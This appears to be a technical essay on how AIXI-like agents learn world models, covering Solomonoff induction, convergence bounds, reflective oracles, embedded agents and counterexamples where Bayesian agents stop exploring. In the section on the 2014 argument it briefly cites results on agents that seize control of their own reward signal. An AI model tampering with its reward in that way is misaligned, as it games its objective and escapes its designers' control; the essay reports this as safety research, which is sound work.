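# How AIXI-like agents learn world models by exploring, and why verification of particular systems does not carry over to them

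## Learned world models and the 2014 claim about verification

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that begins with no fixed picture of its surroundings and learns one by acting in them. Hutter (2000) introduced the theory behind it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers study it because its definition is complete enough to prove things about how such a learner would behave.

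*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is a three-page opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin. They used AIXI to make a two-part claim about safety, giving each part about a sentence. They wrote that agents like AIXI must explore and learn models of the world, unlike systems whose designers supply the model in advance. They added that existing techniques for verifying autonomous systems (roughly, for proving that a system always keeps some stated property) apply only to particular systems and particular utility functions.

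### Actions, percepts and rewards

In the theory, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The observation and reward together make up a percept. For a robot, the action might be a motor command and the observation a camera image. Rewards can be rare, as in a chess game where the reward might stay at zero until the last move.

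The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, based on the history and the latest action. Under this definition, an environment can be complex, its behavior can depend on its entire past, and the agent's mistakes can be permanent. A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

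To compare policies one needs a way of adding up rewards over an endless future. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the standard device, which is to shrink each reward according to how far off it lies:

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $R_t$ is the return from step $t$, $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and all rewards from 459 steps onwards together add at most 0.01 to the return. So $\gamma$ in effect sets how far ahead the agent looks, and the theory has no uniquely correct value for it.

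A policy's value is its expected return in a given environment after a given history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work through a small example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction for good before the reward arrives. They weight the first step's reward by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe then has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always taking the risk has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3. The expected next reward is 1 for either action, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would rate them equally. The risky policy has a lower value only because it may cut off future rewards.

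Finding the best action in general works the same way on a bigger tree. On its own turns, the agent takes the maximum over actions, and on the environment's turns, it takes the average over percepts, weighted by their probabilities. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) compares this to treating the world as a giant chess game. He also replaces the reward with a utility function, which the designer specifies and which assigns a number to each history. The goal is then part of the agent's design instead of coming from outside.

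All of this arithmetic needs the environment's probabilities. An agent that had them could choose well by computation alone, though the computation might be long. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the hard part is that the agent must learn the environment while trying to collect rewards in it.

### AIXI in one formula

Hutter's answer is to put an average in place of the unknown environment. List every environment in some very large class, give each a prior weight, and let the agent plan as though the weighted average were the real thing:

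$$\pi^*_\xi(h) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^*_\xi(h,a), \qquad \text{where } \xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$$

Each environment $\nu$ in the class has a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weighted average $\xi$ is the universal mixture. $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$ is the highest expected return the agent could get after history $h$ if it took action $a$ next and the mixture were the true environment. AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$, so it is the optimal policy in the universal mixture.

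The class contains, loosely, every environment that a computer program could generate. The weights come from a 1964 idea of Ray Solomonoff's. It uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and chooses the program by coin flips. Solomonoff's prior for a string of data is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. A particular program $n$ bits long turns up with probability $2^{-n}$, so every extra bit halves its weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simple ones.

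Suppose an agent can press a lever. One program, 10 bits long, generates a world in which the lever always gives a reward. Another, 14 bits long, generates a world in which it gives a reward three times and never again. (Real programs would be far longer.) The prior odds are $2^4 = 16$ to 1 in favour of the simpler world. After the agent presses three times and collects three rewards, the odds are still 16 to 1, because both programs predicted exactly that. The fourth press rules out one of the programs, and AIXI drops it. If the environments are random, each one's weight instead goes up or down according to the probability it gave to the percept that arrived. In both cases the evidence comes from pressing the lever, so an agent that stops after three presses never learns which world it was in.

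The re-weighted mixture is AIXI's world model, its representation of how percepts depend on its actions. The formula includes no bonus for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI tries an uncertain action only when it expects the information to raise later reward, and stops exploring once it is sure enough. Much of the evidence on learning concerns how often it stops too soon.

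AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it gets the highest expected reward *according to its own prior*, averaged over all the environments in the class. It need not do well in any particular one. Hibbard remarks that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, because an agent that starts out knowing something about roads would drive better. The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, as Leike points out, so there are many AIXIs. Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Hibbard shows that, for any single environment, some choice of machine makes this score depend almost entirely on that environment.

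### Why no computer can run it

Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually halt. AIXI faces this problem because computing its mixture requires finding all the programs that reproduce the history so far. Some candidates will still be running when the machine checks them, and it has no general way to tell whether they will produce the right output or run forever. Wyeth and Hutter describe a related obstacle, which is that no algorithm can filter out the programs that at some point stop making predictions.

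A function is limit-computable if a program can approximate it with answers that eventually settle on the correct value, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter's 2012 survey classified AIXI with a fixed finite lifetime as limit-computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then showed that AIXI with an infinite, discounted future is not limit-computable under the original definition of value. Leike and Hutter give two reasons. Two actions may have exactly equal value, and this tie is hard to detect, even though the agent may then choose either action. The original definition of value also counts only futures in which the interaction never ends. An agent that accepts an action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, and calculates value step by step instead of using the original definition, is limit-computable, though still very far from a program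 anyone could use.

### Three kinds of world model

The 2014 argument turns on where a world model comes from, and three cases cover most of what it needs.

A chess program has a *predefined* model, because its designer writes in the board, the pieces and the legal moves before the first game. The program may search well or badly, but it does not learn the rules by playing. Leike and Hutter note that with unlimited computing power it could play perfectly by expanding the whole game tree.

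In a *parametric* model, the designer fixes the structure and the agent estimates the numbers. Hibbard's book has a diagram of a world with three states, two possible inputs and a probability on each transition. Suppose an agent gets that diagram with the 18 probabilities left blank. Only 12 of them are free, because the probabilities for each combination of state and input must add up to 1. If the agent tries the first input in the first state 20 times and lands in the second state 14 times, its natural estimate for that transition is 0.7. It can keep improving the estimate with more trials, but it can't discover a fourth state, because the structure is fixed.

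AIXI starts with a *universal class* of environments and has to learn the structure of the world, including its states and rules, from experience. In the lever example, it has to learn whether the world contains a counter that runs out after three payments. The designer therefore doesn't know beforehand what the learned model will contain. Hibbard points out that engineers who specify a self-driving car's model can generally anticipate the situations the car will meet and build in a safe response, such as stopping if it fails to recognise an object in the road. Designers of a system that learns its own model, he argues, are less able to do that.

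Some agents have no explicit world model. In 2013 DeepMind built a system that learned seven Atari games from the screen and the score, and beat the best human players at three of them. It estimated the value of each action without predicting the next screen. Researchers call such systems model-free, though Hibbard observes that the learned values must implicitly contain some knowledge of the game. Kim and Lee describe model-free learning as the dominant approach in practical reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents on rewards.

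### The argument of 2014

Muehlhauser and Hibbard begin with the automated trading programs that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012 and nearly bankrupted it. They take this as evidence against the view that AI systems can't do much harm because they are only tools. As systems make more decisions by themselves, people will be less able to check each decision.

They then discuss the tools available to safety engineers, which are formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) and testing. They call both powerful but say that both "lack foresight", because each needs an existing system to prove things about or to test. For techniques aimed at autonomous agents, they cite a 2013 article by Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster. They describe these techniques as limited to particular systems and to avoiding unwanted optima in specific utility functions.

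They say that more capable future systems will have to explore and learn models of the world, as AIXI-like agents already do in theory. They use "AIXI-like" to mean AIXI itself, versions with a utility function in place of the reward, and computable relatives. Because the mathematics is explicit, one can ask what every agent of a certain form would do, and sometimes prove an answer, before any such system exists. Their main examples are results on agents that seize control of their own reward signal.

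Muehlhauser and Hibbard call this way of working exploratory engineering, a term they borrow from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that physical law permits but nobody can yet build. Their model cases are Richard Feynman's 1959 argument that an encyclopaedia could fit on the head of a pin and Turing's work on computation before computers existed. The closest precedent for safety is Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on the confinement problem, whose theoretical model revealed a weakness that computer security researchers then worked on. Muehlhauser and Hibbard present the approach as a complement to verification and testing, so they are pointing out a gap in those methods, not arguing that researchers should stop proving things about real programs.

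The 2014 paper acknowledges that it stretches Drexler's term "exploratory engineering", since AIXI may never lead to a useful design. It also notes that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI is a fruitful path to human-level AI. It excludes AIXI itself from exploratory engineering because engineers can't learn what they might build from an agent that no computer could run. It relies instead on finitely computable variants, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information. The paper asserts that the results it describes don't depend on infinite computation, but it has no room for a proof.

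Hibbard describes such a variant in his book of the same year. He replaces Turing machines with programs that have a fixed memory limit, may make random choices, and contain only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, so every program stops. He cites Seth Lloyd's estimate that the observable universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits to justify the finite limit. The agent scores each program by multiplying its prior weight by the probability it gives to the history so far, then adopts the single program with the highest score. For example, a program that produces observation 1 with probability 0.8 and observation 0 with probability 0.2 gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128.

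A computer can find this program. For any history, there is a program that stores the observations in a table and plays them back. If that program is $n$ bits long, it scores $2^{-n}$, because it gives the history probability 1. Any longer program has a prior weight below $2^{-n}$ and can't give the history a probability above 1, so it scores less. The agent therefore needs to check only the finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer.

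The agent therefore avoids the halting problem, but it relies on a single program, whereas AIXI follows Epicurus's principle and keeps every program consistent with the history. The search time also grows exponentially with the length of the history. Hibbard says that the procedure is impractical and that an agent inside a finite universe wouldn't have the resources to complete the calculation. "Finitely computable" in the 2014 argument means computable in principle. A theorem about such an agent may not hold for the rougher approximations that somebody could actually run.

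### Two claims that can come apart

Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) combine two claims that are better assessed separately. The first is that AIXI-like agents learn their world models by exploring, unlike systems with predefined or parametric models. They don't ask whether these agents explore enough to learn a good model, a question that both theorems and experiments can help answer. The second claim is that existing verification techniques apply to particular systems and particular utility functions, and so don't cover broad classes of learning agents. A proof that held for a wide class of learners, or that remained valid whatever the agent went on to learn, would count against this second claim.

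Neither claim implies the other. A system with a fully predefined model can be too large for anyone to verify. And if a controller limits every steering command to a safe range, an engineer could prove, without examining the learned model, that the commands stay in that range whatever the model predicts. How much safety such properties can provide is a separate and harder question.

Some earlier work fits the verification claim badly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard take their statement of the goal, that a learning agent should stay within set bounds after learning, from a 2006 chapter by Diana Gordon-Spears. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011), published under the name Diana Gordon, she studied agents that follow finite-state plans and adapt them. Her method verifies the plan at the start and after each change, and repairs it if the change has broken a constraint. She also proved that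 certain learning operators preserve whole classes of constraints, so no second check is necessary. That is a general result about a kind of learning, and it came out of verification research. However, a guarantee about changes to an agent's plan falls short of a guarantee about an agent that has to discover what its world is like.

The description of "current systems" also dates from 2014. The authors had in mind Google's self-driving car, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, the chess machine Deep Blue and a walking robot from Boston Dynamics. Even then, the description left out DeepMind's Atari player, which had neither a predefined nor a parametric model and which Hibbard discusses at some length in his book. The description fits today's systems less well. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large network to predict internet-scale data can count as a resource-bounded approximation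 of the universal predictor inside AIXI, though they grant that a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice. Such a network is hard to classify under the 2014 scheme. Its parameters are set by training, as in a parametric model, but no designer has specified which states of the world they describe. It also learns a great deal from text that people wrote, which involves little exploration.

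Verification techniques have also changed since 2014. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) lists several that build formal reasoning into training. One is shielding, in which a monitor blocks actions that would break a formal safety condition. In another, a neural network learns a certificate, which is a mathematical function that proves a property of the controller if the function passes a check. Muehlhauser and Hibbard had the article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster in mind when they wrote "existing verification techniques".

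## What the convergence theorems say the agent learns

Several theorems describe how accurate an AIXI-like agent's world model becomes. They guarantee a good deal about the consequences of actions the agent takes, but much less about actions it never tries. They also assume that the agent gave the true environment some weight at the start, which is hard to arrange when the world contains other learners.

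### How the weights change

After each percept, the agent multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1:

$$w(\nu\mid hae) = w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the latest action and $e$ is the percept that followed. The denominator is the probability that the mixture assigned to $e$, so an environment gains weight whenever it assigned $e$ a higher probability than the mixture did.

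Suppose an action gives a reward with probability 0.8 according to one hypothesis and 0.5 according to another. The agent starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the odds for the first hypothesis are 1 to 4. Each reward multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. After 8 rewards in 10 tries, the odds are $1.6^8 \times 0.4^2 / 4$, about 1.7 to 1, and the first hypothesis has a probability of about 0.63. The agent's forecast of a reward on the next try has gone from 0.56 to 0.69. If the true probability is 0.8, the agent will typically need about 30 tries in total to reach odds of 99 to 1.

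Under the agent's own predictions, the expected value of each weight after the next observation equals its current value. At the start of the example, a reward would raise the first hypothesis's weight from 0.2 to 0.286, and a miss would lower it to 0.091. The mixture gives a reward a probability of 0.56, so the expected weight is still 0.2. Leike uses this property in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* to prove that the weights converge, though not necessarily on the true environment. If two environments make the same predictions about everything the agent tries, their odds never change, as in the earlier lever example.

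### A budget for prediction errors

How wrong can the mixture's forecasts be on the way? The usual score is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. Write $d_t$ for the mixture's expected extra log-loss at step $t$, compared with a forecaster that knows the true environment $\mu$. Added up over the agent's whole infinite life, the expected total has a ceiling:

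$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[d_t]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The bound holds because the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w(\mu)\mu$. So for any sequence of percepts $x$, the mixture's probability $\xi(x)$ is at least $w(\mu)\mu(x)$. (We say that $\xi$ dominates $\mu$.) The ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is therefore at most $1/w(\mu)$, however long the sequence is. The logarithm of that ratio is the mixture's total extra log-loss on $x$ compared with $\mu$, and averaging over the sequences that $\mu$ generates gives the bound. Both forecasts are conditioned on the same actions, so the argument works for any policy.

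If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, roughly one in a million, the ceiling on total expected error is $20 \ln 2$, or about 13.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Forecasting 0.59 when the true probability is 0.8 adds about 0.1 nats. Even if the agent runs forever, the expected number of steps with an error at least that large is therefore no more than about 138.

In a deterministic environment, one can count the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent always predicts the percept to which its mixture assigns the highest probability. If the prediction is wrong, the mixture gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole history falls by at least half. Dominance keeps this probability at or above $2^{-20}$, so the agent can make at most 20 such mistakes.

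These results are strong, but the bound does not limit when the agent's errors occur. If a world behaves simply for a century and then changes, the errors can come after the change. The bound also grows with the length of the program that generates the world. For a one-megabyte program it is about 5.5 million nats, which is finite but too large to reassure anyone who has to rely on the agent next week. Leike adds that the choice of universal machine shifts the bound by a constant, possibly a large one, so no finite-time guarantee holds for all machines. And although Solomonoff's mixture makes few mistakes, it approaches full confidence in the next symbol of a computable sequence more slowly than any computable rate.

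### From forecasts to values

Good one-step predictions aren't enough for making decisions. Two forecasters that give a reward of 1 probabilities of 1/3 and 1/4 will both predict "no reward" every time, so they will make the same mistakes. But they would choose differently between that gamble and a sure payment of 0.3.

An agent that plans needs accurate probabilities for the whole future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a learner gives zero probability only to events that have zero true probability, its beliefs about every future event converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. This is called strong merging, and it covers even statements about infinitely many observations. For example, in a world where all ravens are black, a learner whose mixture dominates the true environment will approach certainty that they all are, though it has seen only finitely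 many.

On-policy value convergence follows. For any environment $\mu$ with positive prior weight and any policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t\to\infty,$$

with probability 1 when $\pi$ interacts with $\mu$. Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ is the value that the agent's mixture assigns to continuing with $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's real value. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them can't exceed the largest disagreement about the probability of any future event, and merging sends that disagreement to zero.

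The important limitation is that the same policy appears in both terms. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while the right always gives 1 in a generous world and 0 in a stingy one. An agent that only pulls the left lever sees the same thing in both worlds, so its weights for them never change. It correctly estimates that pulling left forever is worth 0.5, so the theorem holds, even though in the generous world the agent misses half of the available reward at every step.

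A Bayes-optimal agent might behave like this on purpose. With a discount factor of 0.99, trying the right lever once and then keeping the better one has a higher expected return than staying on the left only if the agent gives the generous world a weight above 1/101. At a weight of 1/200, the agent never tries the right lever, and an agent with a bad enough prior can avoid trying nearly everything. On-policy convergence therefore doesn't guarantee the exploring in Muehlhauser and Hibbard's phrase "explore and learn", only that the agent learns from whatever exploring it does.

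### When the Bayes agent becomes optimal

Hutter (2002), *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves a stronger result for some classes of environments. A policy is self-optimising if its average value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. If any such policy exists, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is self-optimising too, even if nobody has found the other policy.

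The reason is again a short inequality. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy known to exist, and let $\Delta_\nu(\pi)$ be the amount by which policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimal value in environment $\nu$. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ has the smallest weighted average shortfall of all policies, and no shortfall is negative, so

$$w(\mu)\,\Delta_\mu(\pi^*_\xi)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(\pi^*_\xi)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu(\tilde\pi).$$

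If the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so must the Bayes agent's shortfall in the true environment. How small the average shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ has to be for a given guarantee depends on the prior weight. When $w(\mu)$ is 0.1, an average shortfall of 0.001 guarantees that the Bayes agent is within 0.01 of optimal. Guaranteeing the same when $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$ requires an average shortfall of about one hundred-millionth.

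A self-optimising policy exists for the two lever worlds: try the right lever once, then stay with whichever lever is better. The earlier agent never tried the right lever, but this is consistent with Hutter's result, which concerns average reward over a finite lifetime as that lifetime grows. An agent with $m$ steps left and no discounting tries the right lever when the generous world's weight is above $1/(m+1)$. At a weight of 1/200, it therefore experiments if it has at least 200 steps left, and any positive weight is enough if the lifetime is long enough. An agent with a fixed discount factor doesn't give more weight to distant rewards as its lifetime grows, so the reward it risks on one experiment never becomes negligible.

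Hutter shows that self-optimising policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. "Ergodic" means that whatever the agent does, it will eventually return to every state, so no mistake is permanent.

For some classes, no policy does well in every environment. Consider two worlds, each with two doors that lock behind the agent. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. No policy can do well in both. AIXI's class of all computable environments contains this pair, so the theorem's condition fails for AIXI. Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is still always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But Leike later showed that every policy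 is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property gives no reason to prefer one policy over another there.

### If the true environment is missing

All of these results require the true environment to be in the class. If its prior weight is zero, the error bound is infinite, and no evidence can raise the weight because Bayesian updating only multiplies it.

A predictor can still do well if its hypotheses come close to the true environment without including it. Leike considers a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't contain that coin and never fully merges with it, but it contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one, and the fraction of steps on which its predicted probabilities are noticeably off shrinks to zero. However, Shane Legg showed in 2006 that for every predictor there is a sequence that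 always produces whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor has at least an even chance of error at every step.

Some worlds, too, are only partly computable. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) describes sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The repetition is a simple pattern, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that Solomonoff's mixture can fail to learn it. A normalised version, whose probabilities sum to one, does learn it.

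Leike argues that the class of computable environments is probably large enough to include the true environment, since current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a physical system of finite size and energy holds a finite amount of information. This argument is reasonable for a lone agent facing inanimate nature, but it has problems when the environment contains something as complex as the learner.

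An agent that forecasts by running a thousand programs and averaging their results needs more computation than any one of those programs. A world containing a copy of the agent has to do all that computation too, so there is no reason to expect such a world among the thousand. AIXI has the same problem, because its class contains the computable environments and AIXI is not computable. Kusum points out that the problem remains if every program in the class is given a deterministic oracle, a black box that answers questions no ordinary program can, because the best predictor for the enlarged class is again beyond what the oracle can compute.

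### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It remained unclear whether players could hold such beliefs without contradiction, because this requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

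Small classes with this property are easy to find. Kalai and Lehrer give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every available strategy cooperates until a set step or the first defection, whichever comes first, and then defects permanently. A player who thinks the opponent will most likely start defecting at step 50 does best to start at step 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But these players can consider almost no other strategies.

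In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ. If both choose deterministically and have learned to predict each other, the loser of the next round could have foreseen the loss and shown the other side. So at least one of them is predicting or playing badly. They could avoid this by randomising, but a reward maximiser has no reason to randomise unless its two options have exactly the same expected reward. And if each tries to predict the other's move by simulating the other's program, neither simulation finishes.

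*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with the reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "given this history, does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may use the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

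The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions randomly. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to output heads than tails, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which a random answer is allowed. If a program has some chance of never halting, the oracle also divides that probability among the possible outputs. Anyone with access to the oracle can then estimate an output probability by bisection, without running the program. Ten questions narrow it to an interval of width 1/1024.

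An agent can use the same trick to choose between two actions. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\,(V(a)-V(b)+1)$, where $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ are the values of the two actions, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. The oracle returns yes if $a$ is better and no if $b$ is better. If the actions tie, it can return either answer, possibly at random, which is the source of the randomness in matching pennies.

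The class of strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle contains every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and the Bayes-optimal responses to that mixture. The learner therefore belongs to the class it is learning about. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in a computable repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players of this kind will, with probability 1, come within any chosen margin of Nash-equilibrium play and stay there.

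Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no rich class could manage this. John Nachbar's result requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic companion that always picks an action the original plays with more than a fixed minimum probability. The oracle class contains a strategy with no such companion, which at step $t$ queries the oracle for what the $t$-th program would do and does the opposite. A theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young adds a small random real number to each payoff, which breaks exact ties, so the players stop randomising and fail to learn. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so cannot include arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle has enough influence on the mixture's exact values to restore the ties. The reply is mathematically correct, but it means that the result depends on exact equalities between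 values, which are fragile outside a proof.

The result for known games doesn't carry over directly to unknown ones. A Bayesian player who doesn't know the rules may think exploring is too dangerous, so for that case Wyeth and colleagues switch to Thompson sampling, a strategy that explores more. Leike's 2016 thesis covered this case and described the result as a formal solution to the grain-of-truth problem. In the 2025 paper, Wyeth, Leike and their colleagues say that the earlier conference version did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly.

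Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, like the version of AIXI that chooses nearly optimal actions. But there are many reflective oracles, which break ties differently, and the proofs require all players to share the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

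### Partial models and agents that predict themselves

For pure prediction, Kusum uses reflective oracles to relax the assumption that the true environment is in the class. For example, a rule might label images correctly without modelling where the images come from. Kusum completes such a rule by using the mixture's own forecasts for everything the rule does not predict. With a reflective oracle, the completed hypothesis is in the class, so the mixture dominates it. The mixture's extra log-loss compared with this hypothesis is then at most $(K + C)\ln 2$, where $K$ is the number of bits needed to describe the completed hypothesis given the mixture's forecasts and $C$ is a constant. The bound holds on every sequence, even if an adversary picks the images. If a rule gives only upper and lower limits for a probability, the mixture's forecasts approach the permitted range in any world where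 the rule holds. So a learner can pick up a regularity without correctly modelling everything else. The work is a fellowship project from August 2026. Its setting has no actions, so it does not resolve the two-lever problem.

AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead describe embedded agents that hold beliefs over "universes", each of which includes the agent, its learning process and everything else. These agents predict their own actions along with their percepts. If the true universe has positive weight, the same merging theorem applies and the predictions converge. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to get a class that satisfies this condition and still contains all computable universes.

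Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicted its own future actions instead of planning them. In arguing that it converges, they assumed that the agent's policy was in the class of policies it considered, but they gave no class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues supply such a class but leave open a further technical condition on how the agent behaves off its usual path. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of policy and environment classes.

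An agent that includes itself in its world model draws different conclusions from its own choices. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two identical copies of an AI agent playing the prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, since neither copy's choice causes the other's. The embedded agent treats its choice as evidence about what its copy will do, and cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, and philosophers disagree about whether it is the right way to decide. The simplicity prior also favors cooperation, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

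Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but they can stay wrong about actions that no agent takes. An embedded agent that believes the right-hand lever is not worth pulling could therefore stay in such an equilibrium indefinitely.

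## Counterexamples in which the agent stops exploring too early

An agent is in a room where it collects a reward of 0.5 at every step. The room has a door that locks behind the agent if it goes through. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.3 to a world in which the door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and 0.7 to a world in which it leads to a reward of 0 at every step. Staying has an expected reward of 0.5 per step and leaving has 0.3, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays. The room looks the same in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing about the door by staying and never opens it.

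With a prior of 0.6, opening the door is worth 0.6, so the agent opens it on the first step and learns from the first reward which world it is in. Both agents update and plan by the same rules, but only this one learns anything about the door, because they started with different priors.

The door's consequences last for as long as the agent cares about anything, so it has reason to open the door only at a probability above 1/2, whatever its discount factor. Patience therefore doesn't help, although it did with the two levers, where an experiment risked only one step's reward. Waiting doesn't help either, because the agent learns nothing while it waits.

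A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in the limit, it gets as much reward as the best policy could get from the same history in the true environment. The agent that stays is not asymptotically optimal, because in the good world it falls short by 0.5 forever. An agent that opens the door is asymptotically optimal in both worlds. In the bad world, every action behind the door gives a reward of 0, so no policy could do better from there. At a prior of 0.3, the asymptotically optimal choice therefore has the lower expected reward.

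### Every Bayesian agent stops somewhere

Even a broad class of environments or a generous prior may not keep the agent exploring. Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI would meet at least a weak form of asymptotic optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak form. The strong form requires the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value to go to zero. The weak form requires only the average of that gap over the agent's life to go to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

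Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a static prior (one that the designer sets at the start and that changes only through Bayes' rule) is even weakly asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. He returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of that paper's theorem.

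The proof uses a world $\mu$ with two actions, exploit and explore. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring gives no reward and starts a long run of steps that also give none. If the agent explores at step $t$, the run lasts until at most a fraction $1/t$ of the total discount weight from step $t$ onward remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that begins at step 1,000 lasts 688 steps.

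Suppose a Bayesian agent in this world explored infinitely often. Each time it began to explore, its policy's true value would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks towards zero. By on-policy convergence, the agent's estimate of that value would have to shrink towards zero too. But $\mu$ is the true environment and is deterministic, so its weight never drops below the prior weight $w(\mu)$, and in $\mu$ the agent could always get 1/2 by exploiting. The agent therefore always expects at least $w(\mu)/2$ from its best policy. This contradicts the shrinking estimate, so the agent explores only finitely often. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$ and the agent's estimates were already exact, it would begin exploring for the last time no later than step $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million.

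In $\mu$ the agent is right to stop, because exploring there is a waste. A second world matches $\mu$ until the agent has given up exploring, and from then on gives a reward of 1 for exploring. The agent has seen the same history in both worlds, so it doesn't explore in the second one either, and it collects 1/2 at every step when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

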